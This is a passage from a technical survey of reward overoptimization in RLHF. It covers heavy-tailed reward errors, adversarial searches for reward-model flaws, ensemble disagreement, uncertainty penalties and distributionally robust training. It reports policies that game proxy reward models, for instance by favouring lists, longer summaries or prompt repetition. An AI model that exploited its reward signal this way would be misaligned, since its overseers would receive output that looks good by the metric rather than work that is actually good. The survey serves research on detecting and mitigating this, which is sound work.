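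A different penalty can work where heavy tails make the KL penalty fail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward, provided that the tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures that includes the KL divergence as its limit at order 1, and higher orders penalize large probability ratios more. At order 2, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and in the table it grows while the KL divergence vanishes.

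In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy was trained on a smaller reward model, the proxy, and a stronger reward model provided the gold score. Raising the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign made the tail heavy. This leaves the order of all responses unchanged, so ranking accuracy and the choices of best-of-n stay the same. But under a KL penalty, the gold score now rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it usually rose and levelled off. Every run had the same penalty coefficient, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come simply from a stronger penalty.

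### When the error depends on quality

The results for heavy-tailed proxy rewards hold however the error relates to the true reward, but the reassuring result for light tails requires independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all very high proxy scores belong to responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, because no others have errors. The expected true reward levels off at 1, however strict the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but strict selection still favours the better responses within that range.)

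The outcome can also be much worse. In the three-response example, no error exceeds 1, so there is no heavy tail, but the policy still collapses because the one overrated response is worthless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected true reward falls without limit, even though the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true reward. The error's tail is heaviest for the worst responses, so strict selection picks those.

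Dependence between the error and the true reward can even reverse the effect of the tail, so that a lighter tail does more harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a true reward that is never negative and averages 1, with errors that tend to be larger for worse responses. The errors follow a power law, with $P(e>t) = t^{-k}$ for $t \ge 1$. Among responses with a proxy reward above a high threshold $m$, the mean true reward is about $m^{-k}$. At $m = 10$ that is roughly 0.01 for $k = 2$ but 0.001 for $k = 3$. The mean is lower for the lighter tail ($k = 3$) because a large error is then a stronger sign of a bad response.

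If the true reward and the error are jointly normal and the true reward has the larger variance, the true reward keeps rising with optimization, whatever the correlation between them. Knowing the tail of the error distribution is therefore not enough to rank reward models by the harm they will do.

### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. For Starling, they also used the Hill estimator, which is computed from the largest values and should stabilize if the tail follows a power law.

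The OpenAssistant model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but they were still consistent with a light tail.

Random samples contain few extremes, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while its mean proxy reward would rise by less than 0.03. That is more than 500 nats per unit of reward. Keeping only the top-scoring response in about 600,000 would produce the same KL divergence and, they note, increase the reward much more.

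These results are consistent with light tails, but the evidence is limited. The tests measured the proxy reward, and its light tail suggests but does not prove that the error is also light-tailed. A sample of 16,000 provides little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and the two reward models tested may not be representative of others.

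Light tails also do not explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy under a KL penalty to produce text that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates, very high scores became much more common than in a normal distribution. That model's score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. The theorems concern the tail under the reference policy, so this result does not test them directly, but it shows that ordinary samples can miss extreme errors that a policy finds through training.

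Developers could cap proxy rewards, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this causes new errors if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Searching for the worst errors and training on them

Nobody can compute worst-case error over every possible response, but a search can show that it is at least a certain size. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to find errors. They reward it for responses that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. The second model stands in for the true reward, so the method misses any error that the two models share. (Training a policy on the lowest score from several reward models relies on a similar comparison.)

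They compared the search with ordinary overoptimization, in which a policy is trained on the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. A pair of responses counted as a success if the target and the judge ranked the two in opposite orders. The judge was a gold reward model for the first target and human raters for the rest.

| Target reward model | Adversarial search | Ordinary overoptimization |
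|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter Llama model | 99% | 8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

The last three models were among the best on RewardBench, but the search found bad responses that each of them scored highly. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and another to responses without punctuation. Ordinary training seldom reached such errors. For the first target, the overoptimized policy often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. If every reward model has severe errors somewhere, having them does not distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

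Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each with an ordinary response preferred over an adversarial one. After two rounds of searching and retraining, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The RewardBench score barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0, so ranking accuracy on that benchmark barely reflected the greater robustness. The highest gold score also rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the gold score declined later and by less. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF, and adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse.

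This is the best evidence that the errors found by search are related to later overoptimization, since removing them delayed it. But the researchers did not test whether a reward model with worse errors leads to an earlier decline. One of their comparison methods, which trained the reward model on responses taken from other prompts, also made policy training considerably more stable, even though the original model never overrated those responses. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training the reward model on any unusual bad responses, whether or not it overrates them, although adversarial examples still worked better.

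*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model itself to guide a search for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores. Retraining on these responses made reward models more robust on average to changes such as padding and misspelling, but the quality of responses from best-of-n, PPO and DPO stayed about the same. Fixing large errors therefore does not necessarily improve the policy, perhaps because ordinary optimization would not have exploited many of them.

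A weakness in one category can also be a poor guide to harm. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and a version with a deliberate flaw. On average, the models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs. The lowest score in any category was 21%, from the 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2 on pairs where the flawed version left out necessary caveats. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 scored at least 45% in every category.

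In the training runs of Shang and colleagues, however, GRM-Llama-3.2 gave the best results for both Llama policies, while training with InternLM2 ruined the smaller one. The benchmark consists largely of questions about law, policy and compliance, but Shang and colleagues trained on general prompts, so their runs may rarely have included the kinds of prompts on which GRM is weak.

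## Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models

A search for the worst errors shows that a reward model is wrong somewhere, but not how wrong it is about the responses a policy currently produces. Measuring that on-policy error takes human judgments. Disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models for the same task, is a substitute that doesn't require them. If the models give a response very different scores, at least some of them must be wrong about it. A developer can compute this disagreement for any response at any stage of training, but it works as an estimate of error only if the models err in different ways.

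### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning the scores $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_k$ of $k$ reward models into a single reward:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac1k\sum_i \hat r_i, \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i \hat r_i, \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(\hat r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

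Under the mean, one member that badly overrates a response still raises the response's reward, but only by $1/k$ of that member's error. Taking the minimum avoids overrating a response as long as at least one member does not overrate it. The variance penalty lowers the reward when the members disagree, and $\lambda$ controls how much.

The researchers followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In most experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to approximate how often human raters disagree. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting values of the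 layer that outputs the score.

Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization. The mean did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model without label noise, and by about 75% with it. Such percentages depend on where the zero of the gold score lies. The share of prompts on which the ensemble's result beat a single reward model's is easier to interpret (25% label noise):

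| | Best-of-n, 7M | Best-of-n, 44M | Best-of-n, 1.3B | PPO, 7M | PPO, 44M | PPO, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 57.8% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 60.2% | 56.2% |
| Minimum | 58.8% | 58.3% | 71.2% | 57.9% | 62.2% | 62.9% |
| Variance penalty | 61.3% | 58.2% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.0% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. For best-of-n, averaging the reward models' scores achieved most of the benefit. Combining the scores more conservatively mattered more under PPO, especially with the smallest reward models, where averaging was hardly better than using a single model.

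Under PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also prevented much of the improvement. Adding a fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, but a fifth helped little.

In one set of five proxies that differed only in their seeds, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The losses were close together, so this does not contradict the weak link that Gao and colleagues found across larger differences, but it shows that average error misses something that varies with the seed. Disagreement among the ensemble members was more informative. When PPO trained on the mean score, the variance among the members grew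 to between 2.5 and 3 times its initial value. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. Disagreement therefore rose more in the runs that were more prone to overoptimization, although Coste and colleagues did not test whether it was highest on the responses with the largest errors.

### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may share its weaknesses. To measure this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Within each size, they varied only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per size.

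The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones had an average ranking accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 57% of the time if they came from the same run.

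The reward models also scored each other's choices, which shows how much overrating each kind of ensemble can reveal. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the gain was 2.21 points by its own scores. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by those from other runs. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore exposed less than half as much overrating as changing the pretraining seed did. The true overrating may be larger, since this comparison cannot detect an error that all 25 reward models share.

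Taking the minimum or median of the ensemble members' scores makes sense only if those scores share a common zero, and the Bradley-Terry model does not set one. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Ensembles of five helped, and those with different pretraining seeds helped more. A larger T5 reward model compared the selected responses with ordinary samples from the reference policy:

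| 3-billion-parameter reward models | Summaries, best-of-64 | Dialogue, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

For summaries, the choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores, and the plain mean beat the minimum in every row. The cautious rules did slightly better only for the smallest reward models on summaries. Similarly, in Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, caution helped most with the smallest proxies.

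PPO moved the policy further and showed the limits of ensembles. With the 220-million-parameter reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's score for the summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 when a single reward model supplied the reward. When the reward was the mean over five models pretrained with different seeds, the score still fell, from −0.34 to −0.82. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, showed more reward hacking under PPO than evaluation with the larger model.

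### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in behaviour that the ensemble had failed to prevent, and found five. In dialogue, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes false statements less likely. Policies trained on the individual members mostly drifted in the same direction as those trained on the ensemble.

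They selected these behaviours by hand and did not ask people whether each one made the responses worse, and a list is sometimes the better answer. Still, a policy that writes lists six times as often as the people or models in its training data goes well beyond what the comparisons can justify, and the ensemble did not detect this.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that member $i$ has the error $e_i = b + u_i$ on a response, where $b$ is common to all members and the $u_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The mean of $k$ members then has an expected squared error of

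$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{k},$$

while the variance among their scores depends only on $s^2$. Adding members removes the second term and leaves the first untouched. Disagreement is therefore no evidence about $b$ at all. The minimum does somewhat better because it subtracts a margin. If the $u_i$ are normal, the lowest of five scores lies on average $1.16s$ below the centre, so it can offset a shared error up to about that size. With 25 members the margin is still only $1.97s$.

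Which errors the members share depends on how they were trained. If they all start from the same pretrained model, its quirks are part of $b$. Pretraining each member with a different seed moves some of those quirks into $u_i$, but errors that come from the preference data stay in $b$. In the summary data, for instance, people preferred slightly longer texts, and every reward model extended that preference far beyond the lengths it had seen. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses. They tend to understate it far from the training data, where optimization pushes the policy and all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

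This is probably part of why Coste and colleagues reached the more optimistic conclusion. Their labels came from a gold reward model that also judged the results, so any bias in the labels counted as true quality. Much of the remaining error came from random label flips and small proxy models, and averaging models trained with different seeds can remove some of it. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and an outside judge, which made systematic bias visible.

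### One formula for the three rules

Neither group had a principle for choosing between the rules. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three from a single expression. Imagine an adversary who may put unequal weights $Q_i$ on the members in order to make a response look bad, but who pays $\beta$ for every nat by which the weights depart from equal ones. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

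$$\tilde r = \min_Q\Big\{\sum_i Q_i \hat r_i + \beta\sum_i Q_i\log(kQ_i)\Big\}.$$

By the same algebra as for the KL-penalized policy in the background section, the adversary's best weights are proportional to $e^{-\hat r_i/\beta}$, with a minus sign because the adversary minimizes. Putting these weights into the expression in braces gives

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-\hat r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

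When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary cannot afford to move the weights and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and $\tilde r$ becomes the minimum. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\tilde r = \bar r - \frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta} + \dots$$

The remaining terms vanish if the scores follow a normal distribution. The variance penalty is then exact, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

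Response C in the three-response example is rare and worthless. Suppose that eight of ten reward models wrongly score it 1 and the other two correctly score it 0. The mean score is 0.8 and the minimum is 0.

| | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's weight on the two low scores | 22% | 97% | 100% |
| Effective reward $\tilde r$ | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ | 0.79 | 0.40 | −3.20 |

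At $\beta = 0.02$, the variance penalty lowers the reward far below any member's score, which no weighting of the members could do. It also treats unusually low and unusually high scores alike. If eight members score a response 0 and two score it 1, the penalty at $\beta = 0.2$ lowers the reward to −0.20, while the exact formula gives 0.04.

If the same $\beta$ also sets the KL penalty on the policy, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, which is the harmonic mean of the factors $e^{\hat r_i/\beta}$ that the members would apply separately. A harmonic mean stays small if even a few of its terms are small, so a few low scores can keep a response's probability low, and fewer are needed as optimization gets stronger.

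In the example, however, averaging works nearly as well. Suppose all ten members score A and B correctly. At $\beta = 0.02$, where the original reward model gave C a probability of 96%, the mean of the ten scores lowers it to 0.1%, and the formula lowers it to almost zero. If only one member gives C a low score, the mean leaves C at 13%, while the formula still removes it. If no member does, all the rules lead to the original collapse. The formula can also reject the best response, because the members' scores would look the same if C were excellent and the two low scores were the mistakes.

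A small ensemble can also miss a disagreement by chance. If a fifth of the reward models we could train give C a low score, a random set of five will include none of those models 33% of the time. Even for normally distributed scores, the variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* contains no experiment, and its recommended setting is far from what others have used. Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ with a KL coefficient of 0.01, where the formula gives $\lambda = 50$. The paper allows the two coefficients to differ and suggests that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may compensate for an ensemble whose spread does not match its real uncertainty. Uncertainty by itself also does not require caution. The paper derives an optimistic version, $\beta\log\big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{\hat r_i/\beta}\big)$, by averaging over the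 uncertainty without an adversary. This version would give C an effective reward of 0.996 at $\beta = 0.02$.

### Distance from the training data

Five reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several versions that need less. One puts several output layers on a shared network. Another, a LoRA ensemble, trains a small add-on to the network for each member. An earlier comparison found that LoRA ensembles protect better against reward hacking than separate output layers do. A third averages the parameters of several reward models into one, which leaves no disagreement to measure. Members of the first two kinds share even more of their network than members of the fine-tuning ensembles above, so they probably share more errors too.

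Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the entries of a vector $v(x,y)$, the network's internal summary of the prompt and response. They estimate the uncertainty of the score as

$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{v(x,y)^\top M^{-1}\,v(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{training responses}} v\,v^\top,$$

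where $b$ depends on the data and the desired confidence, and $\lambda$ is now a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible. The matrix $M$ records which directions the training data covered. With $\lambda = 1$ and vectors of length one, a response in a direction that no training response shares has an uncertainty of $b$. If 99 training responses lie in the same direction, the uncertainty is $0.1b$, and with 9,999 it is $0.01b$.

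Assuming an infinitely wide network, the gap between proxy and true reward is provably at most $U$ plus a constant, with high probability. $U$ depends on how unfamiliar a response is, so unlike disagreement, it can be large for a response that every member of an ensemble would overrate. But $U$ does not detect bias in the labels. If raters consistently favour longer answers, more of their comparisons reduce the estimated uncertainty without making the reward estimate more accurate.

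They also tested whether the estimate tracks error. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model served as the gold reward model, and the proxy and the policy came from the 7-billion-parameter one. Every ten steps of PPO, they recorded the gap between proxy and gold scores, the last-layer uncertainty, and the disagreement within two ensembles of three reward models each. On both dialogue and summaries, the last-layer estimate rose with the gap about as closely as disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter models did. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap much less closely, and for summaries the correlation was negative.

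This is better evidence than an improved policy would be, but both the gap and the uncertainty grow during training, so almost anything else that grows with training, such as the KL divergence, might also correlate with the gap. A stricter test would compare responses from the same stage of training. The 3-billion-parameter ensemble was also at a disadvantage because it came from OpenLLaMA, a separate reproduction of Llama, so its uncertainty may have been only weakly related to that particular proxy's errors.

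The estimate also helped when used as a penalty during training. When GPT-4 and human raters compared summaries, the policy trained with this penalty won 50% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 30%. It won 64% and lost 26% against a policy penalized by the 3-billion-parameter ensemble's disagreement. Its margins in dialogue were much smaller, at 6.5 percentage points over ordinary PPO and 8.5 over the ensemble-penalized policy.

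### Penalizing unusual responses in best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a related idea to best-of-n. They adapt an exploration method from reinforcement learning that gives a program a bonus for reaching situations that a small network fails to predict, and they turn the bonus into a penalty. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal state after its tenth layer, using ordinary responses from the policy. They treat a larger squared error on a new response as a sign that the response is more unusual, and subtract more from its score.

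The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the reward model came from OpenAssistant. The small network saw only responses to the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at the best $n$ and at $n = 512$:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
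| Smallest penalty, ignoring the reward model | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty limits overoptimization, but these results do not show that it tracks the reward model's error. On the two harder sets, picking the most typical response worked best, and adding the reward model's score only made results worse. Even on GSM8K, adding the score raised the final accuracy by less than a point. Typical responses may simply tend to be correct when the policy usually answers in the right form.

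One of the paper's examples also suggests this. The response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it lacked the closing answer line that the prompt had asked for. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing format, so the penalty may partly work as a format check.

Predicting the internal state more accurately can also make the penalty worse. On GSM8K, full-size predictors had about half the error of small ones but gave lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%), apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well. Predictor size therefore has to be tuned, and the researchers judged it by the accuracy of the final answers, which requires knowing the true reward.

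They prove that the penalty can beat ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows with $n$ when the true reward and the proxy are both linear and responses are normally distributed. In this setting, the proxy's error acts like the independent noise in Wen and colleagues' model, which never lowers the true reward. The theorem also assumes that the proxy is exactly right about every feature on which the small network trained. The penalty would miss errors in familiar features, such as a learned preference for length.

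## Distributionally robust optimization over a set of rewards

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) evaluates a whole policy, whereas penalties for disagreement or unfamiliarity lower the scores of individual responses. DRO selects the policy with the best worst-case result over an uncertainty set, which contains every reward function that is plausible given what is known about the reward model's error. The developer has to decide how to measure that error and how large it might be.

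### Shifts in the data and errors in the reward

Robust training methods for language models protect against two different problems. Prompts or preferences after release may differ from those in training, or the reward function may be wrong. Papers sometimes treat these as one problem. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, say that distribution shift is "also known as overoptimization", although a policy can overoptimize a reward model on exactly the prompts it was trained on.

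Methods of the first kind use a set of data distributions, usually every distribution within some distance of the training data. If the distance is the KL or chi-squared divergence, the set contains only reweightings of the training examples. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein set can include distributions with examples that never occurred in training.

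Sahu and Wells build all three sets around preference data. Their method extends REBEL, which trains the policy by regressing changes in the relative probability of two responses on the difference in their rewards. The robust version minimizes the regression error under the worst distribution in the set. With linear rewards and data that cover the relevant features, they prove that the squared error in the policy's parameters shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the amount of data. Earlier analyses of robust preference training proved only a $\sqrt{d/n}$ bound. Ignoring constants, with 100 features and a million examples, the new bound is 0.0001 and the earlier one is 0.01. In experiments on emotional tone, several objectives from ArmoRM, and helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method did better than earlier robust and ordinary methods, including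 on mixtures of preferences absent from training.

In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) cut each response into up to eight spans, mostly at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 5%, and put more weight on the spans with the highest training loss. For the chi-squared set with radius $\rho$, the robust loss is roughly the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ standard deviations. They used a radius of 0.1 for chi-squared and 0.01 for KL. If some spans make up 10% of the original weight, their share can rise to at most about 19% under the chi-squared set and 14% under the KL set.

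The baseline was RTO, a variant of PPO with a reward for every token. For Llama3-8B, the robust versions raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and did at least as well as RTO on all five mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 37.8% to 40.5% with the KL set and 40.0% with the chi-squared set. Plain fine-tuning on example answers also reached 40.5%, so that gain did not require robustness. The robust versions took about 16% longer to train.

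These results concern unfamiliar tasks and users. Reweighting prompts, comparisons or spans cannot reveal a scoring error that appears in none of them. If no comparison in the training data includes C, the worthless response in the three-response example, C's score remains an extrapolation however the data are reweighted.

### From a measure of error to a penalty

Methods of the second kind treat the reward as uncertain. Users value the same response differently, so Wang and colleagues model the true reward as a distribution over reward functions. They consider every such distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the learned reward model. A policy's average performance depends only on the mean reward, and shifting every reward function by the same amount changes the mean by that amount while moving the distribution the smallest Wasserstein distance. The set therefore reduces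 to all reward functions $\hat r + \Delta$ whose error has size $\|\Delta\|$ at most $\delta$.

The worst value that a policy can have over this set is

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)+\Delta(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \delta\,\|\pi\|_*,$$

where $\|\pi\|_*$ is the largest mean error that the policy could suffer from an error of size 1. Mathematicians call it the dual norm. Choosing how to measure error thus determines how to penalize the policy.

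If $\delta$ limits the error on every response, the worst case subtracts $\delta$ from every policy's value, which doesn't change which policy is best. If $\delta$ limits the sum of absolute errors over all responses (an $\ell_1$ bound), the worst case puts the entire error on the policy's most likely response, and the penalty is $\delta\max_y\pi(y)$. If $\delta$ limits the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, the penalty is the chi-squared bound from the background section, $\delta\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. The worst-case error is then proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it is largest on the responses whose probability increased by the largest factor during training.

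In the three-response example, A is ordinary, B is good, and C is rare and worthless but has the highest score. The table gives the worst-case value of always choosing one response, with each $\delta$ set to the reward model's actual error.

| What $\delta$ limits | Penalty | $\delta$ | Always A | Always B | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | $\delta$ | 1 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0 |
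| Sum of absolute errors | $\delta\max\pi$ | 1 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\delta\max(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\delta\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0 |

Every measure correctly gives C a worst-case value of 0. The first two allow A and B to be just as badly overrated, so C still ranks first. The last two allow only small errors on A and B, because a large error on a common response would have raised the average, so B ranks first. If the policy can mix responses, the root-mean-square version puts 99.3% on B and 0.7% on C, for a true reward of 0.79.

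A KL penalty also corresponds to a set of rewards, defined by a bound on an exponential average of the error. The background section's formula for robust error implies that a policy's mean absolute error is at most $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{|e|/\alpha}]$ for any $\alpha>0$, an inequality that Wang and colleagues also use. Bounding the exponential average requires large errors to be very rare under the reference policy. Other sets lead to rules for combining an ensemble, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows, and to a penalty much like the one that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from the correlation between proxy and true reward.

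The uncertainty can also be in the weights $w$ of the reward model's last layer, which turns the network's internal summary vector $h(x,y)$ into the score $w^\top h(x,y)$. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that letting $w$ change by up to $\epsilon$ gives a penalty of $\epsilon$ times the length of the policy's average summary vector. They criticize this penalty because it pushes all responses in the same direction, whether or not their individual scores are reliable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures a change in $w$ by its effect on the scores of the reference policy's responses. The resulting penalty, $\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$, has the same form as the last-layer uncertainty estimate in the section on ensembles, but $\Sigma$ describes how $h$ varies under the reference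 policy instead of in the training data.

### Minimizing regret instead of maximizing the worst value

Wang and colleagues argue that the worst-case value is too pessimistic. A reward function that makes every policy look bad says nothing about which to choose. They minimize the worst-case regret instead, comparing the policy with the best policy under the same possible reward function:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\delta}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat r+\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r+\Delta].$$

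Problems of this kind are often computationally intractable, but here each prompt can be solved separately if the policy is flexible enough. For a given rival policy $\pi'$, the worst error contributes $\delta\|\pi'-\pi\|_*$. The whole expression is convex in $\pi'$, so the strongest rival always gives one particular response. With the $\ell_1$ bound, the dual norm for a rival that always gives response $y$ is $1-\pi(y)$, and the worst-case regret is

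$$\delta + \max_y\big\{\hat r(y)-\delta\pi(y)\big\} - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r].$$

The worst case adds all of $\delta$ to the reward of a single high-scoring response that the policy rarely gives. A uniform bound on the error had no effect on the worst-case value, but it does change the decision here. It leads to the same policy as an $\ell_1$ bound twice as large, because the error can raise the reward of the rival's response and lower the rewards of the others.

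The best policy has a form known as water-filling. Number the responses from the highest score to the lowest. For a threshold $t$,

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{\max\{\hat r(y_i)-t,\,0\}}{\delta}\quad\text{for } i\ge2,$$

and the top-scoring response gets the remaining probability. To find $t$, first solve $\sum_i\max\{\hat r(y_i)-t,0\}=\delta$. This is the answer unless the scores above $t$ fall short of the top score by more than $\delta$ in total, in which case $t$ rises until they no longer do. With a small $\delta$, nearly all the probability goes to the top response. As $\delta$ grows, the threshold falls, more responses receive probability, and the policy approaches a uniform distribution.

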